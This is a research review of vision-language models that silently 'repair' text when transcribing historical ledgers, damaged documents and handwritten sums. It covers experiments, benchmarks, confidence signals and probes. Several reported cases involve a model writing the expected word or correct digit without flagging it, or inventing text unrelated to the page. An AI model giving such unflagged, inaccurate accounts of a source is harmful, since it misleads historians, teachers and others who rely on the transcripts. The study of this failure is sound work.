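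In other collections, the effect depended on how well Tesseract could read the script. For old printed books, a draft lowered the CER of Fanar-2, a VLM adapted to Arabic, from 19.2% to 15.5%. For manuscripts in Maghribi, a North African style, a draft raised Qwen2.5-VL's CER from 63.9% to 75.8%, worse than Tesseract's own 72.2%. For essays handwritten by schoolchildren, it raised the median CER from 55.8% to 90.9%.

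Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, found less harm from bad drafts. They told four VLMs that the draft was often wrong, sometimes entirely. Drafts with a CER above 90% made no significant difference to any of the four, while drafts with a CER of 50% or less clearly helped three of them. The stronger warning may explain this, but the models and script also differed. Even good drafts, from a program designed for Urdu, often got worse when a weak model corrected them: Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 42% of the lines worse and 40% better.

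In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5, reading without a draft, declined to transcribe 5 of 2,465 lines, much as an editor marks a *gap*, and explained that the handwriting was too hard to read. Those five lines were unusually difficult even for a fluent reader of Urdu. But its average CER on the other lines was about 27%, so it must have guessed at many words without saying so.

### A sugar loaf in a merchant's ledger

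In October 2025, the historian Mark Humphries tested an unreleased version of Google's Gemini 3 on a daybook that a merchant in Albany, New York, kept in 1758. He describes the result in *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* on Generative History. One entry reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The model transcribed 145 as "14 lb 5 oz".

The arithmetic supports the model. The price, 1/4, means 1 shilling and 4 pence, and there were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound:

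1. The price is 12 + 4 = 16 pence.
2. The total of 0 pounds, 19 shillings and 1 penny is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence.
3. The quantity is 229 / 16 = 14 5/16.
4. There are 16 ounces in a pound of weight, so 14 5/16 pounds is 14 lb 5 oz.

At that price, 145 pounds of sugar would have cost £9 13s 4d. So 14 lb 5 oz is almost certainly the right interpretation, but it is a wrong transcription, because Humphries had asked for the text exactly as it appears on the page and the clerk wrote no such units. The model also changed a price from "2/" to "2/0", which means the same thing. A historian studying how clerks recorded weights and prices would get a false answer from this transcript.

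Humphries believes that the model worked backwards from the total, as he had to do himself. But a reader of his post noticed a slightly wider space between the 4 and the 5, and Humphries later printed the figure as "14 5". The model could have inferred the units from that space and the fact that merchants sold loaf sugar by weight, without any calculation. Despite hundreds of attempts to reach that version of the model again, Humphries could not reproduce the result with it, so the result remains a single observation.

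Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test* reports that a later version of the model almost always copied "14 5" when the instruction was repeated, though in its written reasoning it often still interpreted the figure as pounds and ounces. When asked for a transcription with clarifications in square brackets, the model identified the weight correctly in 20 out of 20 attempts. For half a gallon of cordial at 2 shillings and 9 pence, it also supplied the missing price per gallon as "[5/6]". The model now put the knowledge behind its earlier silent repair in a visible note, which a reader can accept or ignore.

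GPT-5.1's output shows that a wrong reading can pass the same arithmetic check. With the prompt that asked for brackets, it typically gave the weight as 15¼ lb and the price as 1/3, or 15 pence. The output described the weight as inferred from the price and the total, but it didn't flag the price as uncertain, although that was wrong too. Humphries faults the model's arithmetic, but 15¼ × 15 is 228.75 pence, a quarter of a penny short of the total, so the transcript would pass a check to the nearest penny.

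Comparing transcripts from several models catches many errors but tends to miss the repairs that all the models make. In 2026, Humphries reported on Generative History that at least one of two other models differed from Gemini 3 Pro at 106 of its 139 errors. At the other 33, all three models made the same mistake, usually by modernising a spelling or changing an abbreviation. Adding a fourth model would have caught 15 of these, but someone would have had to check about 800 flagged words instead of 350. Humphries considers the remaining errors minor, which they are for someone searching for a name or a date, but an editor preparing a diplomatic transcription would have to find and undo every one.

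## Damaged documents where characters cannot be read

When a stain hides part of a word, an editor marks the gap, and a transcription model should do the same or leave the missing characters out. A model that writes the expected word instead may be right, but someone reading the transcript can't tell that it guessed.

Losing text is often less harmful than adding false text. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil-rights archives whose developers feared that a VLM would introduce false claims, so they kept transcripts that a traditional OCR program had made in 2018. One of these transcripts contains only two words from a printed document, but a historian can see at once that something is missing.

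### Labelling characters by visibility

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test of 400 questions about damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. They located the characters of each answer in the image and blurred, covered or faded some at random. Several VLMs then judged whether each damaged character was still visible. The models saw each character on its own, so they could not guess it from the rest of the word.

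The labels determine the correct output. For a damaged image of the word "Beautiful", they are as follows:

| Visibility | Letters | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | B, a, u, f, u, l | Copy them |
| Partly hidden, but a person could read it | e | Copy it, and report it as unclear |
| Unreadable | t, i | Leave a space |

The right answer is therefore "Beau", a gap and "ful". A model that writes "Beautiful" has guessed correctly and still loses marks.

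He and colleagues used the same labels to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM. The model first learned from worked examples of reasoning about damaged words, which other models had helped to write. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that combined separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Each score is

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

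If each hidden letter counts as one space, "Beautiful" is two edits away from the correct answer and scores 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78. Leaving the gap scores 1. The difference is small, but the training method compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that two of eight attempts leave the gap, six guess, and the attempts are otherwise identical. The two that leave the gap have an advantage of 1.73 and the six that guess have −0.58, however small the difference in reward, so training makes gaps more likely. This works only if some attempts leave the gap, which the worked examples help ensure.

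The scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 20.0 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| After worked examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |

The score for clear characters rose almost as much as the score for unclear ones, although He and colleagues present the result as a large reduction in invented text. The model's scores on three ordinary OCR tests changed by at most two points, from about 181, so it probably had not become much better at reading. Much of the gain may have come from the model learning to sort characters into the test's categories.

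The scores also do not show how often the model refused to guess. "Beautiful" and "Beauxxful" are equally far from the correct answer, so a plausible guess and gibberish get the same score.

One comparison does show that the choice of reward matters. When He and colleagues rewarded the model only for clear characters, it apparently became worse at handling unclear ones. Its score on unclear characters was 44.2, well below the 57.3 it had reached from worked examples alone.

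### How often models say that they cannot read something

*MathDoc* (Zhou, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse questions they cannot read, using 3,609 questions from photographs of real school mathematics exams. Experts labelled 673 of the questions unrecognisable because the essential part was covered or fell outside the photograph. A model got credit for refusing if it wrote a marker such as "[Unrecognizable]", explained why it could not answer, or left the question out.

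Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 51% of the 381 unrecognisable multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-VL-30B refused 14%, the smallest share of the ten models, although it was the most accurate at transcribing question text.

The refusals were often wrong too. About 40% of Gemini's and 48% of Qwen's were for multiple-choice questions that the experts considered readable.

Zhou and colleagues report that when models failed to refuse, they often filled in missing details, but in other cases they transcribed the fragments. An editor would also copy the surviving half of a question, as long as the transcript showed where the text breaks off.

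Telling models to admit doubt may have little effect. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) asked two small VLMs questions about text in images and told them to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Judging by their figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never gave that answer. Gemma3-12B gave it for at most about 7% of the questions in any of the four datasets, although roughly half its answers were wrong.

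Later models sometimes decline to transcribe, but not reliably. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) found that models occasionally wrote a long explanation of why an image was too hard instead of transcribing it. They did this for slightly blurred images and for perfectly readable letters that did not form a word. The same model could transcribe the same image when the prompt contained different examples, so a refusal is a poor guide to whether the ink is legible.

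Whether a model refuses can also depend on how much text the user requests. In tests on medieval English legal manuscripts in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), GPT-5.1 refused to transcribe longer cases but, when asked for only the first few lines, invented a text unrelated to the manuscript. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to give its best guess instead of flagging doubtful text with "[?]".

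A model may also produce something that is true of the document but not on the page. *CHURRO* (2025) describes an eighteenth-century Dutch letter that a model could not read. The model's transcription included "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

### Accepting only some readings

If a model rarely flags its own doubts, a separate program can decide which readings to accept and which to send to a person. This is called selective prediction. The program gives each reading a confidence score and accepts those above a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the two standard measures of the result:

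coverage = readings accepted / all readings

selective risk = average error among the accepted readings

If every mistake counts equally, the selective risk is just the share of accepted readings that are wrong. Suppose that a model reads 1,000 fields on damaged forms and gets 120 wrong. A test on forms with known answers might produce these invented figures:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
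|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% |
| 0.50 | 920 | 70 | 92% | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 30 | 80% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% |

An office that can tolerate errors in 4% of accepted fields would choose 0.80. Its staff would check 200 fields and find 90 of the 120 errors.

But suppose that 14 of the 120 errors are silent repairs, and that 12 of these have a confidence above 0.80 because the model wrote what was likely in context. The staff would then find 88 of the 106 other errors but only 2 of the 14 repairs. The overall error rate would fall by more than two thirds, but silent repairs would rise slightly, from 1.4% of all fields to 1.5% of accepted ones.

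Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, base the decision on whether a reading survives small changes to the image:

1. The model reads a cropped image of a word and four versions of it that the program has slightly shifted, cropped or resized.
2. The program discards outputs that are too long to fit in the image.
3. It accepts the most common reading if at least three outputs remain, at least half of them match exactly, and the rest are not too different.

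They tested this on photographs of words in everyday scenes. On one set of 3,000 images, the program accepted 89.5% of the readings by LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM. Runaway outputs, which have at least twice as many character errors as the word has characters, fell from 3.4% of readings to 0.03%.

Ordinary mistakes were much harder to catch. About 23% of the readings the program accepted were wrong, compared with 87% of those it withheld. That works out to about 626 wrong readings accepted and 273 withheld, so the program caught only 30% of all wrong readings. It also took 4.5 times as long as reading each image once.

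Checking length alone may not be enough. When Karamolegkou and colleagues withheld outputs based on their length for the Greek and Arabic books, the median error rate did not improve in either language.

### What confidence scores detect

The most obvious confidence score is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, but this reflects the model's expectations as well as the ink. If a stain completely covers a digit, the probability depends entirely on the context. In a serial number, each possible digit might have a probability of 0.1, which would rightly look uncertain. But if the digit is part of a sum and the arithmetic strongly favours a 3, the model could write 3 with 95% confidence without seeing any of it.

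Gong and colleagues compared token probability with their own method at similar coverage, between 90 and 96% on the same 3,000 images. The average CER among accepted readings was:

| Model | Everything accepted | Chosen by token probability | Chosen by altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Token probability did not help with Gemma3, since the accepted readings were slightly worse than the full set. With GLM-OCR, a VLM specialised for OCR, token probability did almost as well as the much slower method.

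Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues compared more signals. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when the model was right or abstained when it was wrong. The averages over their four datasets were:

| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 43% | 50% |
| Model's own rating of its answer, from 1 to 5 | 60% | 46% |
| Token probability | 67% | 66% |
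| Agreement among five answers | 65% | 71% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 75% | 73% |

Qwen would have scored about 57% by refusing every question, so its own ratings added very little. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. Probes trained on one dataset also worked when the researchers covered text with white boxes or added visual noise, but they did not always work on other kinds of question. A probe trained on charts, maps and web pages averaged only 54% on the other datasets, while agreement among answers reached 68% without any training.

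These experiments show that several signals can help find wrong readings, but not whether any of them finds repairs, because nobody planted errors or separated repairs from other mistakes. Gardella and colleagues also did not establish whether the invented text in their Uruguayan transcripts came with measurable uncertainty.

Comparing repeated readings would miss any repair that a model makes every time, like Marker's "dentist" for "denturist". It is more useful for unclear characters, where a small change in the image can alter the model's guess.

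### Unclear marks and clear ones

The first of the five predictions is that repair becomes more likely as the marks become less clear. Models do fill in text they can't see, but these experiments do not measure how the rate changes with legibility. A direct test would be to print *avejas* at several levels of blur and count how often a model writes *abejas* at each.

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) varied legibility by having people film packages, books and other objects while walking backwards. Current VLMs became less accurate when the text was less than about 20 pixels high. But the words on a package are usually the expected ones. A model that has read "Nutrition Facts" can guess that "Calories" comes next, and a correct guess looks the same as a correct reading.

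Tang and Shin also trained models on these videos, rewarding them for producing the words visible in the sharp opening frame. They acknowledge that this could reward guessing when later frames no longer show those words, the opposite of the behaviour He et al. rewarded. Even so, Tang and Shin's smaller model inserted 0.80 words per real word after training, down from 1.83, so it did not simply learn to invent more.

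Poor images may make repairs harder to establish, because they cause more misreadings of every kind. On scan-like images of handwritten sums, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found clearly more repairs than expected by chance in seven of ten models, one fewer than they had required.

Models can also report a familiar word in place of what is written when people can read the text easily. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, changed MOTEL to MMOTEL and PULL to PULLa in photographs of signs, and models still gave the original words. They then collected 1,730 examples with many isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare names, some of them partly hidden or faint. GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and people scored 96.8. Since people could read nearly everything, illegible text cannot explain most of the difference.

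Liu and colleagues found that layers of the model with more attention on the text in the image favored the wrong word less. Mixing some activity from the layer with the most attention on the text into the last layer raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8. The improvement suggests that the model still held some of the information missing from its output, though most of the errors remained.

A model can therefore learn to flag smudged characters and still repair clearly written ones. Suppose a program accepts any digit with a probability of at least 0.80. A half-hidden digit in a serial number fits 3 and 8 equally well, so each has a probability of 0.5 and the program flags it. In the pupil's sum, the digit is a neat 5, and its shape alone would give 5 a probability of 0.99 and 3 a probability of 0.01. But a model that has seen almost only correct sums might, before considering the shape,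 give 3 a probability of 0.999 and 5 a probability of 0.001. Bayes' rule then gives 3 a probability of about 0.91, so the program accepts the 3 without flagging it.

Training on damaged documents does not necessarily stop a model from silently repairing clearly written mistakes. A model can learn to leave gaps by recognising blurred edges or faint ink, and a neat 5 has neither. On the undamaged parts of ordinary documents, the written word is usually the expected one, so a model earns the same reward whether it reads the word or predicts it. To learn to copy mistakes as well as leave gaps, a model would also need to train on clearly written mistakes, like the misspelled pages Wang and colleagues used.

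## Handwritten sums with one wrong digit

Silent repair is easier to study in arithmetic than in ordinary text. A sum has one correct answer, and a wrong digit is as normal a symbol as the right one, so its shape doesn't reveal the mistake. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used DiploMat to test whether vision-language models repair such mistakes more often than their ordinary misreadings would explain. They also investigated whether the models misread the pupil's digit or read it correctly but write a different one.

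### Building a false sum from real handwriting

The handwriting comes from CROHME, a series of competitions in recognising handwritten mathematics. The competition data record each writer's pen strokes and which strokes belong to which symbol. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's program uses them to make pairs of sums:

1. It picks a true sum with one addition, subtraction or multiplication, such as 37 × 9 = 333.
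2. It changes one digit, in the answer or on the left-hand side, by one, two or three. This might give 37 × 9 = 533.
3. It assembles both sums from symbols that one person wrote, all on the same line and at a matching size.
4. It uses the same drawing of every unchanged symbol in both sums, so the two images differ only in the changed digit.

The program chose every digit, so nobody has to judge afterwards what the writer meant. The pages are less realistic, though, because homework is rarely this tidy.

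Each model had to transcribe the image into LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, and output nothing else. Each model transcribed every image three times, once always choosing the most likely token and twice with some randomness. Because the instruction ruled out explanations, the test cannot show whether a model would otherwise have flagged a doubtful digit.

### Why a count of repairs proves little

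Machines can swap digits without any expectation about the numbers. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (David Kriesel, 2013) describes scanning a construction plan on a Xerox copier. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85.

Kriesel had switched text recognition off. To save space, the copier divided the page into small patches, and when it matched several patches as identical, it stored one and reused it for the others. It sometimes matched a 6 with an 8. The false 8 looked sharp because it was a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. Xerox confirmed the fault, which had been in its software for eight years and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

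If a worksheet had contained the mistake 17 × 4 = 66, such a copier could have changed it to the correct 17 × 4 = 68. A VLM that tends to confuse 6 with 8 will also repair some sums by accident. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore calculate how many repairs each model's confusions would produce, a baseline they call the confusion null.

They first count how often the model reads each digit as each other digit. This gives a table of probabilities *C*, in which *C*(5→3) is the probability of reading a written 5 as a 3. For a false sum with written digits *w* and true digits *t*, the probability that a misreading happens to be a repair is

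*q* = [*C*(*w*₁→*t*₁) × *C*(*w*₂→*t*₂) × …] / [1 − *C*(*w*₁→*w*₁) × *C*(*w*₂→*w*₂) × …]

The numerator is the probability of reading the changed digit as the true one and every other digit correctly. The denominator is the probability of misreading at least one digit.

Take 37 × 9 = 533, which has six digits. Suppose that the model reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 1% of cases. Then

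*q* = (0.98⁵ × 0.01) / (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ 0.0090 / 0.114 ≈ 0.079

Out of 100 misreadings, about 7.9 would be repairs by chance. If the model makes 30 repairs, the ratio of observed to expected repairs is 30 / 7.9 ≈ 3.8. For a model that reads a 5 as a 3 in only 0.1% of cases, the same 30 repairs would give a ratio of about 38.

The calculation covers only misreadings that keep the operator and the number of digits, because every repair keeps both. It also assumes that a model misreads each digit independently.

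The result depends on where the table of confusions comes from. A model that relies on arithmetic will misread fewer digits in true sums, so a table measured on true sums would understate the confusions and make the ratio too high. For their main test, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore measured the confusions on copies of the sums in which a handwritten triangle replaced the operator. An expression such as 37 △ 9 has no defined answer, so arithmetic cannot help the model read the digits.

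A model met their criterion if the lower end of the 95% interval for its ratio was above 2, after a correction for testing several models. They chose 2 instead of 1 so that a baseline estimate as low as half the true value could not produce a positive result by itself.

### Results on new handwriting

This design was their second attempt. In the first test, they predicted that at least four of five models would repair false sums more often than they misread true sums as false ones, but the prediction failed. They then adopted the confusion null and ran further tests with it. Because they chose this measure after a failure, they regard only one later test as fully confirmatory. Before generating that test's 300 new pairs in the handwriting of 105 people, they fixed the criterion and predicted that at least 8 of 10 open models would meet it.

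Nine of the ten did. With three readings of each false sum, every model had 900 chances to make a repair:

| Model | Repairs | Expected by chance | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 2.4 | 12.7 | 4.6 to 38.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 6.8 to 28.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 to 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 to 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 9.1 to 32.6 |
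| InternVL3.5-38B | 62 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 6.8 to 57.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 49 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 to 23.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 9.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 24 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 to 20.9 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 26 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 5.3 to 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 3.7 to 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 to 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2.1 to 28.1 |

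Together, the ten open models made 431 repairs, when about 42 were expected. Measuring the confusions on true sums, or on the digits without any operator, lowers the expected total only to 35 or 38.

Of the three commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 met the criterion and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. This difference is no reason to trust Sol more than Claude, because Sol made 10 repairs and Claude 11, their intervals overlap between 2.1 and 7.5, and Sol misread too few sums for the test to be conclusive. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also added Claude after seeing the results for the other two. A weakness of Luna's result is that only a third of its transcriptions of true sums had the form of a sum, and most of the rest were unrelated notation.

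Sol transcribed 94% of true sums exactly but 86% of false ones, and Claude transcribed 94% and 83%. Repairs account for only about one percentage point of each gap. The two images in a pair differ in a single digit, so correct arithmetic probably helps these models read the other digits too. If so, relying on arithmetic makes them more accurate on correct work but less faithful on incorrect work.

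In an earlier test on 400 pairs, GLM-4.6V-Flash repaired 1.8% of false sums, 31 times as often as expected, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 10.4%, 12 times as often as expected. The ratio of actual to expected repairs is evidence that arithmetic affects what the models report, but Qwen's repairs would cause a teacher more trouble because they are more frequent. GLM's ratio fell from 31 to 2 on the new handwriting. With so few repairs, the ratio is too unstable to rank models by.

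In the two model families where a comparison is possible, the larger model made fewer repairs. Gemma's rate was 6.8% with 12 billion parameters and 3.3% with 31 billion, and Qwen3.5's was 8.0% for the smaller model and 6.4% for the larger. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes. In one picture a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most models, asked what he wrote, gave the correct answer, 114. The paper's figures mostly show larger models relying less on expectation, although Ma, Zhuang and colleagues say that scale does not help. When a picture contradicted the answer InternVL3.5 had given without it, the model kept its old answer 52% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 30% with 38 billion. Scientific and mathematical scenes were the hardest for every model, and even the best of the 24 kept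 its old answer in about a quarter of all conflicts.

### Checking other explanations

If Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's baseline were too low in general, models would also misread the written answer as other wrong answers more often than it predicts. For 37 × 9 = 533, these include 433 and 633. The models gave such answers at most 0.65 times as often as predicted. A ratio below 1 is unsurprising when repairs make up so many of the misreadings.

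Illegible handwriting could also explain the repairs. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed each model the digits of 400 false sums three times, without the operator or equals sign, and kept only the sums whose digits it read correctly every time. Nine of ten models still met the criterion. On the new handwriting, 218 of the 431 repairs changed digits that the model had read correctly all three times without the arithmetic. These digits could still have been ambiguous, because a model that misreads a digit one time in five will read it correctly three times in a row about half the time. But when Kawakatsu and Ishiyama predicted repairs from how often the model had misread each particular digit, they expected only 14 of the 431.

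Four specialist recognisers, trained on handwritten mathematics but not on large amounts of ordinary text, repaired 3 of 1,600 false sums, against 1.5 expected. This suggests the effect depends on something the VLMs have and the recognisers lack, although the test had only a 55 to 92% chance of detecting a tenfold excess in any one recogniser.

When the same false sums were given as typed text, no VLM repaired more than 0.7% of them, and five repaired none. So a habit of writing correct sums doesn't fully explain the repairs in handwriting. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were instructed to copy the typed sums exactly, but even with a similar instruction, one model repaired 6.2% of the handwritten sums.

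The models also produced the result of the particular calculation on the page. In the test on 400 pairs, when they transcribed the left-hand side correctly but mistranscribed the answer, they wrote the arithmetically correct answer 543 times, against 27 expected. They never wrote the answer a different operator would have given.

When one wrong digit makes an inequality false, many different digits would make it true again, so the context does not single out an answer as it does in a sum. Models turned false inequalities into true ones about as often as chance predicts, with ratios between 0.6 and 1.6. This supports the second of the five predictions, that repair is more likely when the context allows fewer alternatives, more strongly than the tests on printed misspellings did. Support for the third prediction, about closeness, is weaker. The combined ratio was 19 when the wrong digit was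 one away from the right one and 13 when it was three away, but numerically close digits, such as 5 and 6, do not always look alike.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also each transcribed 60 false sums and 15 true ones, without knowing which were which. One read 53 of the false sums as written and the other 57, and none of their ten mistakes gave the true sum. This shows that people can read most of the handwriting, but it is weak evidence about how often they repair sums. Someone who repairs 2% of false sums would make no repairs in 60 about 30% of the time, and two such people would both make none about 9% of the time. Several of the models had repair rates near 2%. The two readers also knew that the test was about wrong digits, which would have encouraged them to read digit by digit. A teacher working through thirty exercise books has less reason to read that way, and nobody has tested teachers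 on these sums.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama chose the placebo answers, legibility checks, typed copies and human readers after seeing the data. Other checks might have given less favourable results, so these are weaker evidence than the main test, but it is reassuring that such different checks agree.

### One digit, two questions

The most revealing test keeps a digit fixed and changes what surrounds it. Suppose that someone has written a 5 that a model sometimes takes for a 3. The program places this 5 at the end of two sums:

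- 19 + 6 = 25, where arithmetic supports the 5
- 17 + 6 = 25, where arithmetic supports a 3

The pixels of the 5 are identical in both images, so if the model writes 3 more often in the second sum, the arithmetic must be the cause.

With 300 such digits, all ten open models wrote a given digit more often when the left-hand side of the sum made it correct. The difference ranged from 2 to 29 percentage points, while the four specialist recognisers showed almost none. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama set the criterion for this comparison before collecting the readings.

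They then asked about the last digit alone, using the same images. The effect nearly disappeared. To rule out a difference between two separate conversations, they later had each model give the digit and the whole sum in one reply:

| What the model wrote | Effect of the arithmetic, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The whole sum | 2.1 to 29.1 |
| Only the digit | 0.0 to 4.4 |
| The digit, then the sum: the digit | −0.6 to 3.3 |
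| The digit, then the sum: the sum | 0.2 to 17.9 |
| The sum, then the digit: the digit | 0.9 to 12.1 |

In one model, 13.7% of replies to sums like 17 + 6 = 25 first gave the digit as written, then on the next line transcribed the sum with the digit that would make it correct. The reverse, a corrected digit followed by a sum with the written one, occurred in at most 1.4% of any model's replies. When the sum came first, the digit tended to match it, so asking a model to check a digit it has just repaired is much less useful than asking for the digit before it transcribes the sum.

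This is the clearest support so far for the fourth prediction, that repair depends on whether the task is to read the whole or single letters. It agrees with Johnston and McClelland's experiment on people who concentrated on one letter position.

Small changes in a question's wording can also affect how often models correct a student's error. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked models what number the student had written as the answer. Mistral-Small-3.2 gave the correct result instead of the written one in 14% of its replies, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 8%. The planned test failed because too few models met the criterion, but a repeat on new handwriting confirmed the effect in the two models they had named in advance. They then asked for a copy of the number even if it was wrong, and Gemma's rate fell to zero.

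Some models may have treated the original question as a request for the correct answer. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama erased the answer from the image, one model still gave an answer 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12B did so only 2% of the time, so that reading of the question cannot explain all of its errors.

### The written digit inside the model

The replies that contain both digits suggest that the model still has information about the written digit when it writes the other one. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested this by training a probe to identify digits from the model's internal activity. When arithmetic supported a digit other than the written one, the probe identified the written digit from the activity at that part of the image in over 99% of cases, while the two models transcribed it correctly in only 80% and 57%.

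Other experiments in 2025 and 2026 found the same gap with pictures of objects. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs pictures such as one of a blue banana. They measured how much a model's internal activity differed between the blue banana and a yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". How strongly a model registered the colour barely predicted its answer.

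Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that later layers of VLMs often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. This is weaker evidence, since a model can attend to the right place and still misread what is there. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) is closer to the two-question test. It found that five models made more wrong final decisions when the wording created a very strong expectation, even if they had answered every question about the visual evidence correctly.

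A probe can show that information is present but not why the model fails to use it, so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tried to find where in the network the arithmetic affects the output. They first used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the token the model would write if it stopped there. In the four models they examined, the digit became readable only in late layers, 62 to 87% of the way through the network. At the last layer, changing the left-hand side of the sum shifted the balance between the two digits far more when the model was transcribing the sum than when it was only naming the digit.

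They had also predicted that in repaired transcriptions the written digit would lead the arithmetically correct digit at some earlier layer before falling behind. This held for two of three models. But the written digit led about as often in sums where a triangle replaced the operator, which left no arithmetic to override it. The result therefore does not show that a model first settles on the written digit and then changes it.

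Blocking part of a model's attention gives better evidence of a cause. As a model transcribes 17 + 6 = 25, it can draw on the "17" and "6" it has just written. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama prevented models from attending to those digits from the equals sign onwards. Across seven models, the share of images where the model preferred the digit supported by arithmetic fell from 2.3–15.7% to 0.7–6.0%. Blocking the same number of random tokens changed that share by at most 0.7 percentage points. In free transcription, the repair rate fell from 30% to 7% in one model and from 21% to 3% in another.

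The model's own text is one source of the expectation, but there must be others, because seven of ten models still met the criterion when they had to write the answer before the left-hand side. On the 300 new pairs, blocking attention reduced both the actual repairs and the number expected by chance in all seven models, and the ratio of the two clearly fell in only one. The logit-lens comparison between the two questions and the attention test were both added after the data were collected.

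Writing out their reasoning does not seem to help models either. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3.8-27B repaired sums at a similar ratio, and the effect of the left-hand side on how it read identical pixels rose from 7 to 13 points. Ma and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a Qwen model more likely to keep an answer that contradicted the picture.

### Ideal reader or override

Two explanations fit much of this. A model may combine the evidence from an ambiguous digit with a reasonable expectation, as an ideal reader would under Bayes' rule. Or it may have good evidence for the written digit but override it when writing out the sum.

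Kawakatsu and Ishiyama lean towards the view that models override what they read, partly because the models repaired digits that they could read in isolation. But an ideal reader can do this too. Suppose that 80% of sums are correct and that each of the others has one random wrong digit in a three-digit answer. There are 26 possible wrong answers, so before the reader considers the ink, the odds in favour of the correct answer over any one wrong answer are 0.8 / (0.2 / 26), or about 100 to 1. If the ink favours a written 5 over the correct digit by 99 to 1, an ideal reader will consider the two digits about equally likely.

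The size of the effect is also within reason. Switching from a sum that supports the 5 to one that supports the 3 should change an ideal reader's odds by a factor of about 100 × 100 = 10,000. When the four models transcribed whole sums, the average changes at the last layer corresponded to factors of roughly 300 to 40,000, if the reported figures are natural logarithms. The results for typed copies also fit an ideal reader, because typed digits leave no uncertainty for arithmetic to resolve.

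The difference between the two questions does not fit an ideal reader, which has one estimate of what is on the page and should give the same digit whether it writes that digit alone or as part of a sum. For the digit alone, the corresponding factors were only about 2 to 25. Some replies contained both answers. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama acknowledge that a model might combine the evidence sensibly only while it writes the sum. This seems the best description of their results, but such a reader is not ideal, because how much weight it gives arithmetic depends on the format of its answer.

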